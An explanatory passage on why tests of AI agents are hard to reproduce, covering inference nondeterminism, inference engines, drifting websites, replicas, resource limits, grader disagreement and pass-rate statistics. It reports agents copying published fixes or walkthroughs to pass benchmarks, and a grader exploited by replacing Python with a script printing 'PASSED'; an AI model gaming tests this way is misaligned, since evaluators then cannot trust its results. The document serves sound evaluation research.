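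Verma also compared ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In principle, a tiny numerical change could have a larger effect in a mixture-of-experts model because it could send a token to a different sub-network. The first experiment seemed to confirm this. When Verma ran one prompt in five different batches, an ordinary Qwen3 model produced two distinct answers and a mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model produced four.

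That result did not hold up when Verma repeated the experiment five times. The ordinary model produced one distinct answer and the mixture-of-experts model produced two, but a larger ordinary model also produced two. Another mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-20b, averaged 3.8 distinct answers, so the two types of model may still differ. However, the models also differed in size and design, and Verma did not record which sub-networks processed the tokens. The evidence supports only the claim that the mixture-of-experts models tested were at least as sensitive to the batch as the smaller ordinary model.

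### The same model on another engine

Pape and colleagues ran five models on five inference engines and on a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library, with the same model weights, prompts, number format and GPU. They used greedy decoding and processed one request at a time so that batching could not affect the results.

The largest difference was 16.6 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems on the reference program and 61.9% on the Ollama engine. Both scores stayed the same in 12 runs with different seeds, so a tester with only one of the two programs could repeat the test many times without learning that the other gives a different score.

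Rounding was not the main cause of this gap. Ollama added an extra token to the start of each prompt, even when the researchers told it to leave the prompt unchanged. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens, although mathematical working often has to repeat numbers. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing the extra token raised it by 7.4. The two gains come from separate experiments, so they should not be added together.

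Correcting such defaults did not make the engines agree completely. Prefix caching and other optimisations still changed results on a set of 198 science questions by as much as 3.5 points, or seven questions. When tokens had exactly equal scores, one engine, LMDeploy, chose between them according to which part of a parallel calculation finished first. Finishing order can therefore still affect which token an engine selects, even though Thinking Machines Lab ruled it out as a cause of differences in the token scores themselves.

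The engine also affected safety results. Pape and colleagues tested the models with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model produce what it should refuse. The success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines, while a Llama model resisted the attacks on every engine. A developer who tests for jailbreaks on one engine and serves customers on another has therefore not tested the system those customers will use.

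Readers of published results often cannot tell which engine produced them. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 papers from major conferences whose authors had run language models on their own machines. Of the 2,257 that came without code, only 36% named the engine.

### Deterministic modes in current engines

Developers who run their own models can now turn on batch invariance in some engines. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as beta. An earlier version of the page listed only NVIDIA GPUs of the H100 generation or newer as supported, but the current one also lists older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel. The tested models include large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b.

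SGLang, another engine, has had a deterministic mode since September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In one of the paper's tests, the engine processed prompts in random batches 50 times. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode produced one. SGLang's current documentation lists prefix caching as compatible with deterministic mode on several attention backends, but not on FlashInfer.

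Both engines also accept a seed at temperatures above zero. Standard sampling functions can give different results when the batch changes, even with a fixed seed. LMSYS therefore replaced SGLang's function with one that computes each request's random numbers from that request's seed.

Turning on a deterministic mode does not guarantee that it works on a particular machine. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried the first version of vLLM's code for this mode, and every small model they tested still gave outputs that depended on the batch. They had not tested the model for which vLLM's developers had claimed success. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, monishver11 describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on one type of GPU with the mode turned on, but passed on other hardware. Before relying on a deterministic mode, a developer should send the same prompt in batches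 of different sizes on the GPUs that will run the release test, and compare the outputs.

### Models behind someone else's server

Many companies rent a model from a supplier and send it requests over the internet. They usually cannot choose the engine, the kernels or the batch. Some suppliers have let customers set a seed, but without guaranteeing identical outputs. OpenAI describes its seed as a "best effort" and returns a code with each answer, the system fingerprint, that identifies the configuration used. The code changes when OpenAI alters the numerical set-up of its servers, which may happen a few times a year. OpenAI says outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is not uncommon even then.

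Even this limited control may be disappearing. In a question on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer points out that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and that the newer one has no seed.

A fingerprint at least lets a tester notice some changes. Without one, the customer sees only that the answers are different when a supplier alters its servers or puts a new version of the model behind the same name. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three bugs in its serving systems had made some of its Claude models' answers worse over several weeks. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for longer inputs, and another sometimes made the software discard the most probable token. A customer who ran a release test during those weeks could have rejected a sound candidate because of these bugs.

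Pape and colleagues advise testers to repeat important evaluations of hosted models and to treat the results as valid for a particular time. The same advice applies when a routing service passes each request to one of several suppliers and the customer cannot fix the route. Testers should also keep the date and the fingerprint with each result, because otherwise a later change may look like a change in the candidate.

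Eventually the supplier withdraws the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists when the company will remove its models and products. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would remove older image models on December 1, which gave them six months to finish any tests that needed those models. Agent software can disappear too. The next day OpenAI announced that Agent Builder, its product for assembling agents, would shut down on November 30. A developer who expects to rerun a test years later is safer with a model whose weights are public, because the developer can keep copies of the model and the engine.

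### The case against deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab treats variation at a temperature of zero as a bug to fix. Joshi and colleagues object to making identical outputs the default goal, arguing that a language model defines a range of possible answers with different probabilities and that a single fixed answer conceals that range. They report that tests with one deterministic answer per prompt underestimate rare but dangerous outputs, including successful jailbreaks, which appear when testers draw many samples and vary the prompts.

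Suppose the refund agent skips the check of the original charge 3% of the time at the temperature the shop uses with customers. At a temperature of zero, it might check the charge in every one of 1,000 test runs. But about 30 of 1,000 real customers would get a refund without the check, and on a day with a high exchange rate the shop would overpay all of them.

This is a good argument against testing with a single greedy answer, but a much weaker one against deterministic inference, because the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang work at temperatures above zero. A tester can run the refund scenario with 1,000 different seeds, see about 30 runs without the check, and then repeat any of those runs exactly to find out what went wrong. The tester can also vary the wording of the prompts.

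Accidental variation is also a poor substitute for deliberate sampling. Eight of the 1,000 answers about Feynman contained "New York City", but that share depended on how the server happened to batch the requests, so it did not estimate how often the model would choose those words at a normal temperature. At a temperature of zero, rounding errors can change a token only when another token is almost equally likely. A dangerous output with a probability of 3% might therefore never appear, however many times the tester repeated the prompt.

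Joshi and colleagues call identical outputs extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests (which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work) and some audits. For most other purposes, they want the frequencies of different outcomes to stay stable from one set of runs to the next. The two sides therefore disagree less about release testing than the paper's title suggests with its claim that deterministic inference "kills".

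Because deterministic mode is slower, a developer may test in it but serve customers with the faster standard kernels, which round differently. The failure rate measured in the test then applies to a slightly different system from the one customers use. The developer can avoid this mismatch by running the repeated samples on the production configuration and keeping deterministic mode for investigating failures, although a failure found in the production configuration may not reappear in deterministic mode.

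## How tools, websites, machines and graders change between runs

Even if the refund agent's model computed the same probabilities every time, its test could give a different result, because most of the scenario lies outside the model. The exchange rate may change, a software package may be updated, or the model playing the customer may leave out the order number. A tester can keep some of these constant. Live websites are the hardest to control because they belong to other people, who change them without notice.

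### How fast tasks on live websites expire

Mind2Web is a set of tasks on 137 real websites that comes with saved copies of the pages. About a year after its release, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried 780 of the tasks on the live sites for *WebCanvas* and found that 96 (12%) had expired because the sites had changed. The rate for web tasks in general is probably higher, since they had already excluded every task that mentioned a particular date or time. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a later count in which nearly half of the Mind2Web tasks were out of date within two years.

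If 12% of the tasks in a release test on live websites break within a year and nobody removes them, an unchanged candidate that scored 95% at the start would score about 84% at the end.

A change to a website can also break the grader while leaving the task possible. To reduce this risk, Pan and colleagues grade only the steps that every route to the goal must include. If the task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, the agent has to reach the page of upcoming films, filter by genre and sort by popularity, but it may filter and sort in either order. The grader identifies most steps by the page's address, which a redesign is less likely to change than the position of a button. The team also recorded a working series of actions for each task and replayed it regularly to check that it still worked. In three months they had to repair 18 of their 542 tasks, a rate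 of about 13% a year. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) still considers this kind of grading less reliable because websites keep changing.

### Keeping a live test up to date

Repairs that keep a live test usable also change it. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) audited WebVoyager, a popular set of 643 tasks on 15 live sites, and how developers had run it. One developer removed 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Another changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. Some evaluators counted a run as a failure if the site showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, and others did not say how they scored such runs. Few reported which country they tested from, although ESPN's homepage hides some sports in some places and European rules can add a cookie banner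 that the agent has to dismiss.

Akkil and colleagues then wrote a revised version of WebVoyager with stricter rules and used it to test OpenAI's web agent, Operator. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes its own web agent. Operator scored 68.6%, while OpenAI had reported 87% on WebVoyager. The tasks and the grading also differed between the two tests, so the gap does not measure how much the web had changed. But the two figures show that the name of a live benchmark is not enough to identify which test was run.

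Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, describe a more careful routine for testing Microsoft's small web agents. They update time-sensitive tasks so that an agent can still complete them, run each model three times and report the average. If a website blocks the service that hosts their browser, they rerun the task without that service. They refreshed 270 tasks for the new edition of their own benchmark.

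Averaging three runs reduces the effect of luck, but it does little to protect against drift if all three happen within a few days, while the web is nearly the same. Comparisons with older scores also remain doubtful. The largest Fara-1.5 model scored 89.3% on WebVoyager, and Awadallah and colleagues compared this with Operator's published 87%. OpenAI obtained that figure earlier, after removing an unknown number of tasks, so the 2.3-point difference is poor evidence that either agent is better.

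### Replacing live search with a fixed collection

A search engine can change its ranking even when the pages stay the same. BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard search questions, uses the live web, so both the pages and their ranking can change between runs. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a fixed version in which every agent searches the same 100,195 documents.

The researchers started with BrowseComp's 1,266 questions and answers and asked OpenAI's o3 model to find web pages that supported each answer. The model gave no usable evidence for 124 questions, and the researchers dropped another 137 because they could not download all the pages. Human checkers spent over 400 hours on the work and rejected 175 more. For the remaining 830 questions, the team added pages that looked relevant but did not contain the answer, to keep the search difficult.

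Chen, Ma and colleagues kept the documents fixed and changed only the search tool. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, an older method that matches words, and 70.1% with a newer tool that matches meaning. GPT-4.1's score rose from 14.6% to 35.4%. Two versions of a commercial search engine would probably differ less than these two tools.

The fixed version leaves out a third of the original questions and keeps only those for which o3 or a human checker could find evidence. It also makes the search easier in one respect, because 100,000 documents are a tiny fraction of the web. Larger collections are now in use. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus questions with a collection of 553 million documents, and on other questions with a copy of the English Wikipedia from 1 November 2023. A fixed collection of any size cannot test whether an agent can find newly published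 information.

### When the agent finds the answer online

Live internet access can also change what a test measures. Many coding benchmarks ask an agent to fix a real bug that programmers have since fixed in public. If the agent can reach the project's website, it can copy the fix, and the test then measures its ability to find a fix rather than write one.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's article for Cursor, examines 731 runs of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. A second model read the records and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. Most of these found it on the public web, and some found it in the project's version history, which came with the test files. Cursor has a commercial interest in the question because it sells a coding model and the article recommends Cursor's own benchmark, which uses private code.

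Jain then ran the test in a sealed environment that hid the version history and blocked internet access except to software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score of an older model, Opus 4.6, dropped by less than one percentage point.

Opus 4.8's score fell much less than the amount of copying would suggest. If 63% of its successes came from retrieved fixes, those runs contributed about 55 points to its score, but sealing the environment lowered it by only 14 points. The model could apparently solve most of the copied tasks by itself, so when a model looks up an answer, a tester can conclude that the run is invalid but not that the model lacks the skill.

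*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks it had passed. With the code-hosting site GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them. The 114 lost passes are about 16% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, close to Cursor's 14 points.

Independent evidence also comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a search of CAISI's old test records for cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, at least 0.3% of the runs succeeded because the model found the solution online. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% succeeded because the model read or installed a newer version of the code. In one example, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for the secret string that solves the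 puzzle and submitted the string.

CAISI's findings confirm that agents do this, but at rates far below Cursor's figure. CAISI tested older models, and Jain's result for Opus 4.6 suggests that the behavior has quickly become more common. CAISI also used different benchmarks, and its figures are lower bounds. The closest support for Cursor's figure therefore comes from Dan and colleagues, who studied the same benchmark. According to CAISI's *Background* to its findings, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up answers to question-and-answer tests on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. Performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked the site.

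When an agent looks something up online, its result depends on a page outside the test. The agent may pass while the page is online and fail after someone removes it. Testers may also run the same test under different rules without knowing it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly state which to use, so the centre learned of the difference by reading other testers' records.

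CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its hacking tests, agents may install packages and visit a list of approved sites, because the old records also showed legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. A test with no internet access can underestimate what an attacker with a normal connection could do with the model, which matters when the test is meant to detect dangerous skills. Testers should report the access they allowed alongside the score. *XRepoSkill* (2026), which removes both the network and the version history, warns that its results are not directly comparable with those from the official set-up.

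Cutting the connection does not always stop agents from looking up the solution. In one Cybench task, CAISI's agents found it in a configuration file that someone had left in the test environment.

### Frozen copies of websites

Testers can use a frozen copy of a website instead of the live one. The simplest kind is a set of saved pages, like those in Mind2Web. An agent can follow the recorded route through them, but it cannot explore, because the other pages are missing. A working replica is more useful. WebArena, for example, has 812 tasks and four web applications that testers run on their own machines.

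A replica of a website stays the same until the tester changes it, and it allows tests that would be unacceptable on the real site. Awadallah and colleagues built six replicas of services such as email, calendars and marketplaces to produce training data for their agents. An agent can send a message or complete a purchase there without affecting anyone, and the program restores the database before the next run. The grader can also compare the database before and after the run, which is impossible on someone else's website.

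Saved pages make tests less realistic. Pan and colleagues tested agents on 40 tasks, first with saved pages and then on the live sites. On the saved pages, MindAct, a model trained on such pages, chose the right action at 44% of the steps, and GPT-4 did so at 28%. On the live sites, MindAct completed 26% of the required steps and GPT-4 completed 41%. The two measures differ and 40 tasks is a small sample, but a release gate based on the saved pages would have ranked MindAct above GPT-4, even though MindAct did worse on the live sites.

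Testers can control some of the web's variation by using replicas of websites. Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopaedia, a news site and a shop for *TIMEWARP*, each in six designs modelled on different eras of the web. The tasks and data stay the same, so a difference in score must come from the design or from chance. They found that agents working from screenshots were more vulnerable to a change of design than agents working from text, and that text-based agents became brittle after training on a single version.

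*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) did something similar with replicas of three business applications. It tested agents that reuse procedures learned on an earlier version of a site, and their success rates fell when the site changed. The most damaging change was a pop-up window that appeared during the task and blocked the agent's clicks. In the replica, the tester decides when the window appears and can repeat the test exactly, whereas a live website might show it in one run and not in the next.

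Yuan, Yin and colleagues claim that existing web benchmarks cannot be realistic, reproducible and scalable at the same time. Live sites are realistic but change over time, while replicas are reproducible but lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and slow connections of real sites. Both kinds of benchmark take a lot of manual work, which limits how many tasks a team can produce.

WebForge is an attempt to avoid this conflict. Four AI agents plan a task, build a small website for it, add advertisements, cookie notices and simulated delays, and check in a real browser that the task is solvable. Of the 1,260 tasks generated, 934 passed the check. Each website is a set of files that opens in a browser and needs no outside service.

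The conflict among realism, reproducibility and manual work is two separate problems. Coding agents are already reducing the manual work. Awadallah and colleagues needed only three to five rounds of human review to turn a coding agent's first attempt into a usable replica. The conflict between realism and reproducibility is more fundamental, because unexpected change is part of what makes the live web realistic. WebForge can add pop-ups because its designers know that websites have them, but it cannot add a redesign that will happen next year. It makes frozen tests more realistic and much less work to produce, but the claim that it resolves the conflict goes too far.

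### Services, software packages and the date

The refund agent relies on an outside currency service, even though it does not browse the web. The service could rename a field in its replies, add decimal places or limit requests per minute, and any of these changes might make the agent fail. Some suppliers let customers request a particular version of a service, which keeps the format of the replies the same. The exchange rate can still change, so the shop has to serve it from a saved record.

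Software packages in the test environment cause similar trouble. A command that installs a package without naming a version usually fetches the newest one, so two containers built from the same instructions a month apart may differ. In one of Jain's examples, the task was to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent could not reproduce the bug because the installed copy of jq was a version from after the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution.

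A missing package can make results just as misleading. One SWE-Bench Pro task had a test that needed SoftHSM, a program missing from the container. The testing software skipped that test, and the grader counted the skipped test as a failure whatever the agent had written. Dan and colleagues discarded the task.

The usual remedy is to specify an exact version of every package and keep copies in the saved image. This is harder when an agent may choose packages during the run. CAISI left the internet on in its coding tests so that agents could get the packages they chose, but some agents used the connection to look at newer code. A local store of packages, fixed on a certain date, avoids both problems.

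The correct answer to a test can depend on the date it is run. Suppose a shop accepts refund requests for 30 days after an order, and the order in the test database is dated 1 March. The agent should grant the refund on 20 March and refuse it on 20 April. If the grader passes only a refund, an agent that follows the policy will start to fail in April.

More than 75 of the WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates, such as a search for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. Evaluators moved the dates forward, but many did not explain how. The choice of date affects the difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar one month at a time. Akkil and colleagues replaced the dates with a rule, so the stay in Bali always begins 20 days after the test and lasts four days. They also changed a request for locksmiths who are "open now" to one for locksmiths who are open at 10 a.m.

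A tester can instead set the container's clock back to the original date. This works well for the refund scenario if the order database, the policy and the currency record are all inside the container. Live services cause problems because they use their own clocks. The agent may even be unable to connect to them, because a computer rejects a secure website's certificate if the computer's clock is set earlier than the certificate's start date.

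### What earlier runs leave behind

If an agent refunds $108 in a test run and nobody clears the ledger, the next run starts with $108 already refunded. A second correct refund brings the total to $216, and the grader fails an agent that did nothing wrong. The shop can prevent this by restoring the database from a saved copy before every run. If the refund also goes to an outside payment company, the shop also needs a test account it can reset.

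Files left over from a run can also affect how that run is graded. SWE-Bench Pro's original software graded each solution in the same container the agent had used. In 44 runs, the agent had edited files that belonged to the hidden tests, and the grader could not install its own versions. In other cases, old compiled files made the grader run the original code instead of the agent's fix.

An agent could also exploit this arrangement. Dan and colleagues wrote a simple program that changed none of the code it was supposed to fix. It replaced the machine's Python executable with a script that printed "PASSED", and it received full marks. They now save the agent's changes, apply them to a fresh copy of the container and grade the result there.

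### How memory limits changed a benchmark score

Two testers can use the same container image, with the same packages and data, but give the agent different amounts of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured the effect of this difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents solve technical tasks by typing commands.

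The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has separate settings for the amount it guarantees and the limit above which it stops the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary rise in memory use could end a run. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's scores did not match those on the benchmark's official leaderboard, which used a more lenient service.

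Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from the strict limit to no limit, using the same Claude model, agent software and tasks each time.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within chance variation |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the resource limit to about three times the recommended amount reduced crashes but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the runs that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut infrastructure errors by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost 4, because the extra resources helped the agent solve tasks it could not solve before.

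One task asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some agents begin by installing a large set of data science packages, which works if there is plenty of memory. Under a strict memory limit, the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other agents write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which takes much less memory. A strict limit therefore rewards methods that use little memory, while a generous one rewards agents that make good use of large tools. Either could be a sensible test, but scores obtained under different limits are not interchangeable.

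The effect was smaller on SWE-bench because its tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's problems ten times each and found that giving the agent five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends stating both a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher limit for each task, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount is close enough. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the testers used matching configurations. Resources affected scores in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

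Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because some tasks have time limits and the model responds more slowly when many customers are using it. It did not measure this effect.

Larger machines can also cause failures. On SWE-Bench Pro, Python's testing software sometimes set its own number of parallel workers and started as many as 128 to run small test files. It then crashed and reported that it had run no tests. Dan and colleagues limited it to four workers.

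A crash in a test of dangerous capabilities can be mistaken for evidence of safety, so the developer should provide at least the resources that a realistic attacker could afford.

### When a model plays the customer

In the refund scenario, a second model plays the customer, and its messages vary for the same reasons as the agent's. Suppose the agent passes 95% of the time when the customer gives the order number and 60% of the time when the customer leaves it out. If the simulated customer leaves it out in 10% of conversations, the agent passes 91.5% overall. If an update to the customer's model raises that share to 40%, the agent's pass rate falls to 81%, even though the agent has not changed.

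Awadallah and colleagues avoid this variation by not simulating a user when they test their agents. Fara-1.5 often stops to ask for missing information or for permission. In tests, the software always sends the same reply, which tells the agent to continue without inventing anything or taking a step that needs approval. This method can't show whether the agent asks useful questions or uses the answers well, so the grader for their own benchmark gives no credit for asking. The researchers removed the option to ask from rival agents that had not learned to use it, which means the agents in the comparison did not all have the same tools.

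The shop needs to know how its agent handles questions, so a single fixed reply would not be enough. It could split the test into two scenarios, one with the order number in the customer's first message and one without it. If both opening messages are written in advance, the biggest difference between conversations no longer depends on chance. A model can still improvise the customer's later replies, and the shop should record that model's version and settings as carefully as the agent's.

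### Graders that disagree about the same run

A program can grade some tasks the same way every time, for example by adding up a ledger. Many web tasks have no such check, so testers ask a model to read the record of the run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Akkil and colleagues cite evidence that automatic graders for WebVoyager disagree with human graders on 20% to 40% of runs. Yuan, Yin and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-4o agreed with people only 68% of the time when it judged agents' work.

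Errors on this scale distort scores. Suppose a grader reverses 20% of passes and 20% of failures. A candidate that really succeeds 90% of the time would score 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and one that succeeds 80% of the time would score 68%. Both would miss a 75% threshold, and the gap between them would shrink from 10 points to 6.

People also disagree, so a human verdict is not a perfect standard. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, had two people read the same 200 agent runs and label the reasons for failure. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that would occur by chance:

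κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of cases in which the two graders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two graders agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. The two people reached 0.66. The model Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.51 when Shi and colleagues compared its labels with the reference labels. Explaining a failure is harder than deciding whether one occurred, so these figures do not apply directly to pass-or-fail grading.

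Graders disagree much less when the task leaves little to interpret. In TIMEWARP, where most answers are known in advance, simple programs and a GPT-5.1 grader gave the same verdict on 99.87% of the runs that Ishmam and Marino compared. Clear rules also help human graders agree. Akkil and colleagues wrote down what counts as success for each task, including acceptable variations, and their human graders then agreed 95.9% of the time.

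When a task needs judgement, several graders give more consistent results than one. CAISI combines the verdicts of several models when it searches for cheating, because a single model occasionally misses a case or raises a false alarm. This reduces random errors but not a bias that all the models share.

A change in the grading rule can reverse a verdict even if the grader makes no mistakes. In the first version of Awadallah and colleagues' benchmark, an agent failed if it stopped at a page asking for the customer's personal details. This rule encouraged agents to invent the details, so the new version counts stopping there as a success if the agent cannot properly continue without them. Grading the recorded runs under both rules would show how much of a change in score comes from the new rule.

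## What a pass proves when the test cannot be repeated

Suppose the refund agent passed its test last month. Nobody recorded the exchange rate, and the currency service has since changed the format of its replies, so the shop cannot run the test again under the same conditions. The shop knows that the agent made one correct refund, but before releasing the agent, it needs to know how often the agent would make a wrong one.

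### How many passes rule out a failure rate

If an agent fails each run with probability p, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails half the time will pass a single run half the time, so one pass does little to rule out a 50% failure rate. It would pass ten runs in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so ten passes rule that rate out fairly well.

To find the highest failure rate that n passes leave open, a tester can ask which rate would give such a streak only a 5% chance:

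(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Passes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

With more than about 20 passes, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper and applies it to AI safety tests. For example, if a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

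*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives the general rule as "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count". The bound is the worst case that the results leave open, and the true rate may be far lower. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same formula for false alarms, warns that the formula does not give the probability of any particular rate. To get such a probability, the shop would have to assume something about the agent before the test. If it assumed that every failure rate was equally likely, one pass would make it 95% sure that the rate was below 78%. That limit is lower than the 95% failure rate the bound allows, but it is still no basis for a release.

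If the shop could repeat its test, 58 more passes would lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 95% to just under 5%. The bound stays at 95% when the test can't be repeated, because a run next month under different conditions would be the first run of a different test.

### When the runs are not independent

The formula assumes that the failure probability is the same in every run and that no run affects another. In *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies this kind of bound to software trained by trial and error, the tester meets these assumptions by resetting the simulator between runs so that nothing carries over, and by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for each run.

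A live environment easily breaks the assumption that runs are independent. Suppose the refund agent never compares its refund with the original charge, so it overpays whenever a euro costs more than $1.10, which happens on one day in five. The shop runs the test 59 times in one afternoon, all at the same exchange rate. There is then an 80% chance that every run passes and the shop reports a failure rate below 5%, even though the agent overpays on 20% of days. If each run had drawn its rate independently, the chance of 59 passes would have been 0.8⁵⁹, or about two in a million.

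Spreading the runs over 59 days would help, but less than it seems, because exchange rates move slowly and can stay low for a whole season. Recording the rate and replaying it keeps the conditions constant and makes the bound valid, but only for those conditions. Fifty-nine passes with the rate held at $1.08 do not show how the system would perform on a day when it is $1.12. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one mix of inputs does not limit failures on another unless the tester has a reason to connect the two.

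Similar test cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. When cases come in families of m variants, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, a standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In one of Kaur's examples, with families of 25 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide, but any such correlation makes a clean result less informative, because it makes that result more likely at a given failure rate.

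### Allowing retries and requiring every scenario to pass

Some teams rerun a failed test and accept a later pass. If a scenario passes half the time and the gate allows three attempts, the candidate gets through unless all three fail:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

An agent that overpays on half of its refunds would therefore pass this gate seven times in eight.

A gate that requires every scenario to pass on one attempt can make the opposite error. If a candidate has 40 required scenarios and passes each 98% of the time, the chance that it passes them all is

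0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

The gate would reject this candidate more often than not, usually on a different scenario each time. To pass the gate 95% of the time, the candidate would need to pass each scenario 99.87% of the time. If 98% is only the average across scenarios, the chance of passing all 40 is below 45%. For example, a candidate that always passes 39 scenarios and passes the last one 20% of the time averages 98% but passes all 40 only 20% of the time.

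Whether the gate is wrong to reject the candidate depends on how much harm each failure does. If a failure is only a clumsy reply, a 2% failure rate may be tolerable, and the gate is then too strict. If a failure is a wrong payment that the shop cannot accept, the gate is too lenient, because it still passes the candidate 45% of the time.

Allowing one retry per scenario raises each scenario's pass rate from 98% to 99.96% and the chance of passing all 40 to 98%, but it also lets a scenario that fails half the time pass 75% of the time. The final "pass" looks the same in both cases, so a team that allows retries has to keep the result of every attempt.

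### At least one success or success every time

If a system attempts a task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Testers estimate both from a larger number of runs. If a task succeeded in c of m runs, they calculate what would happen if they drew k of those runs at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

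pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the refund agent passed eight of ten runs, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these contain only passes. The estimate of pass^5 is therefore 56/252, or 22%. The estimate of pass@5 is 100%, because only two runs failed, so any five must include a pass. Testers then average these estimates over all tasks.

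pass^k suits the refund agent, where one wrong payment matters, and pass@k suits a test of attack skills, where one success matters. A perfect pass^k still has to be read with the upper bound. Five passes in five runs leave open a failure rate of up to 45%.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used both measures in *Humanity's First Exam* to test 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all.

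| Model | One attempt | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than seven points on one attempt but by 29 points on the strict score, so the two models would appear similar if a release decision were based only on single attempts.

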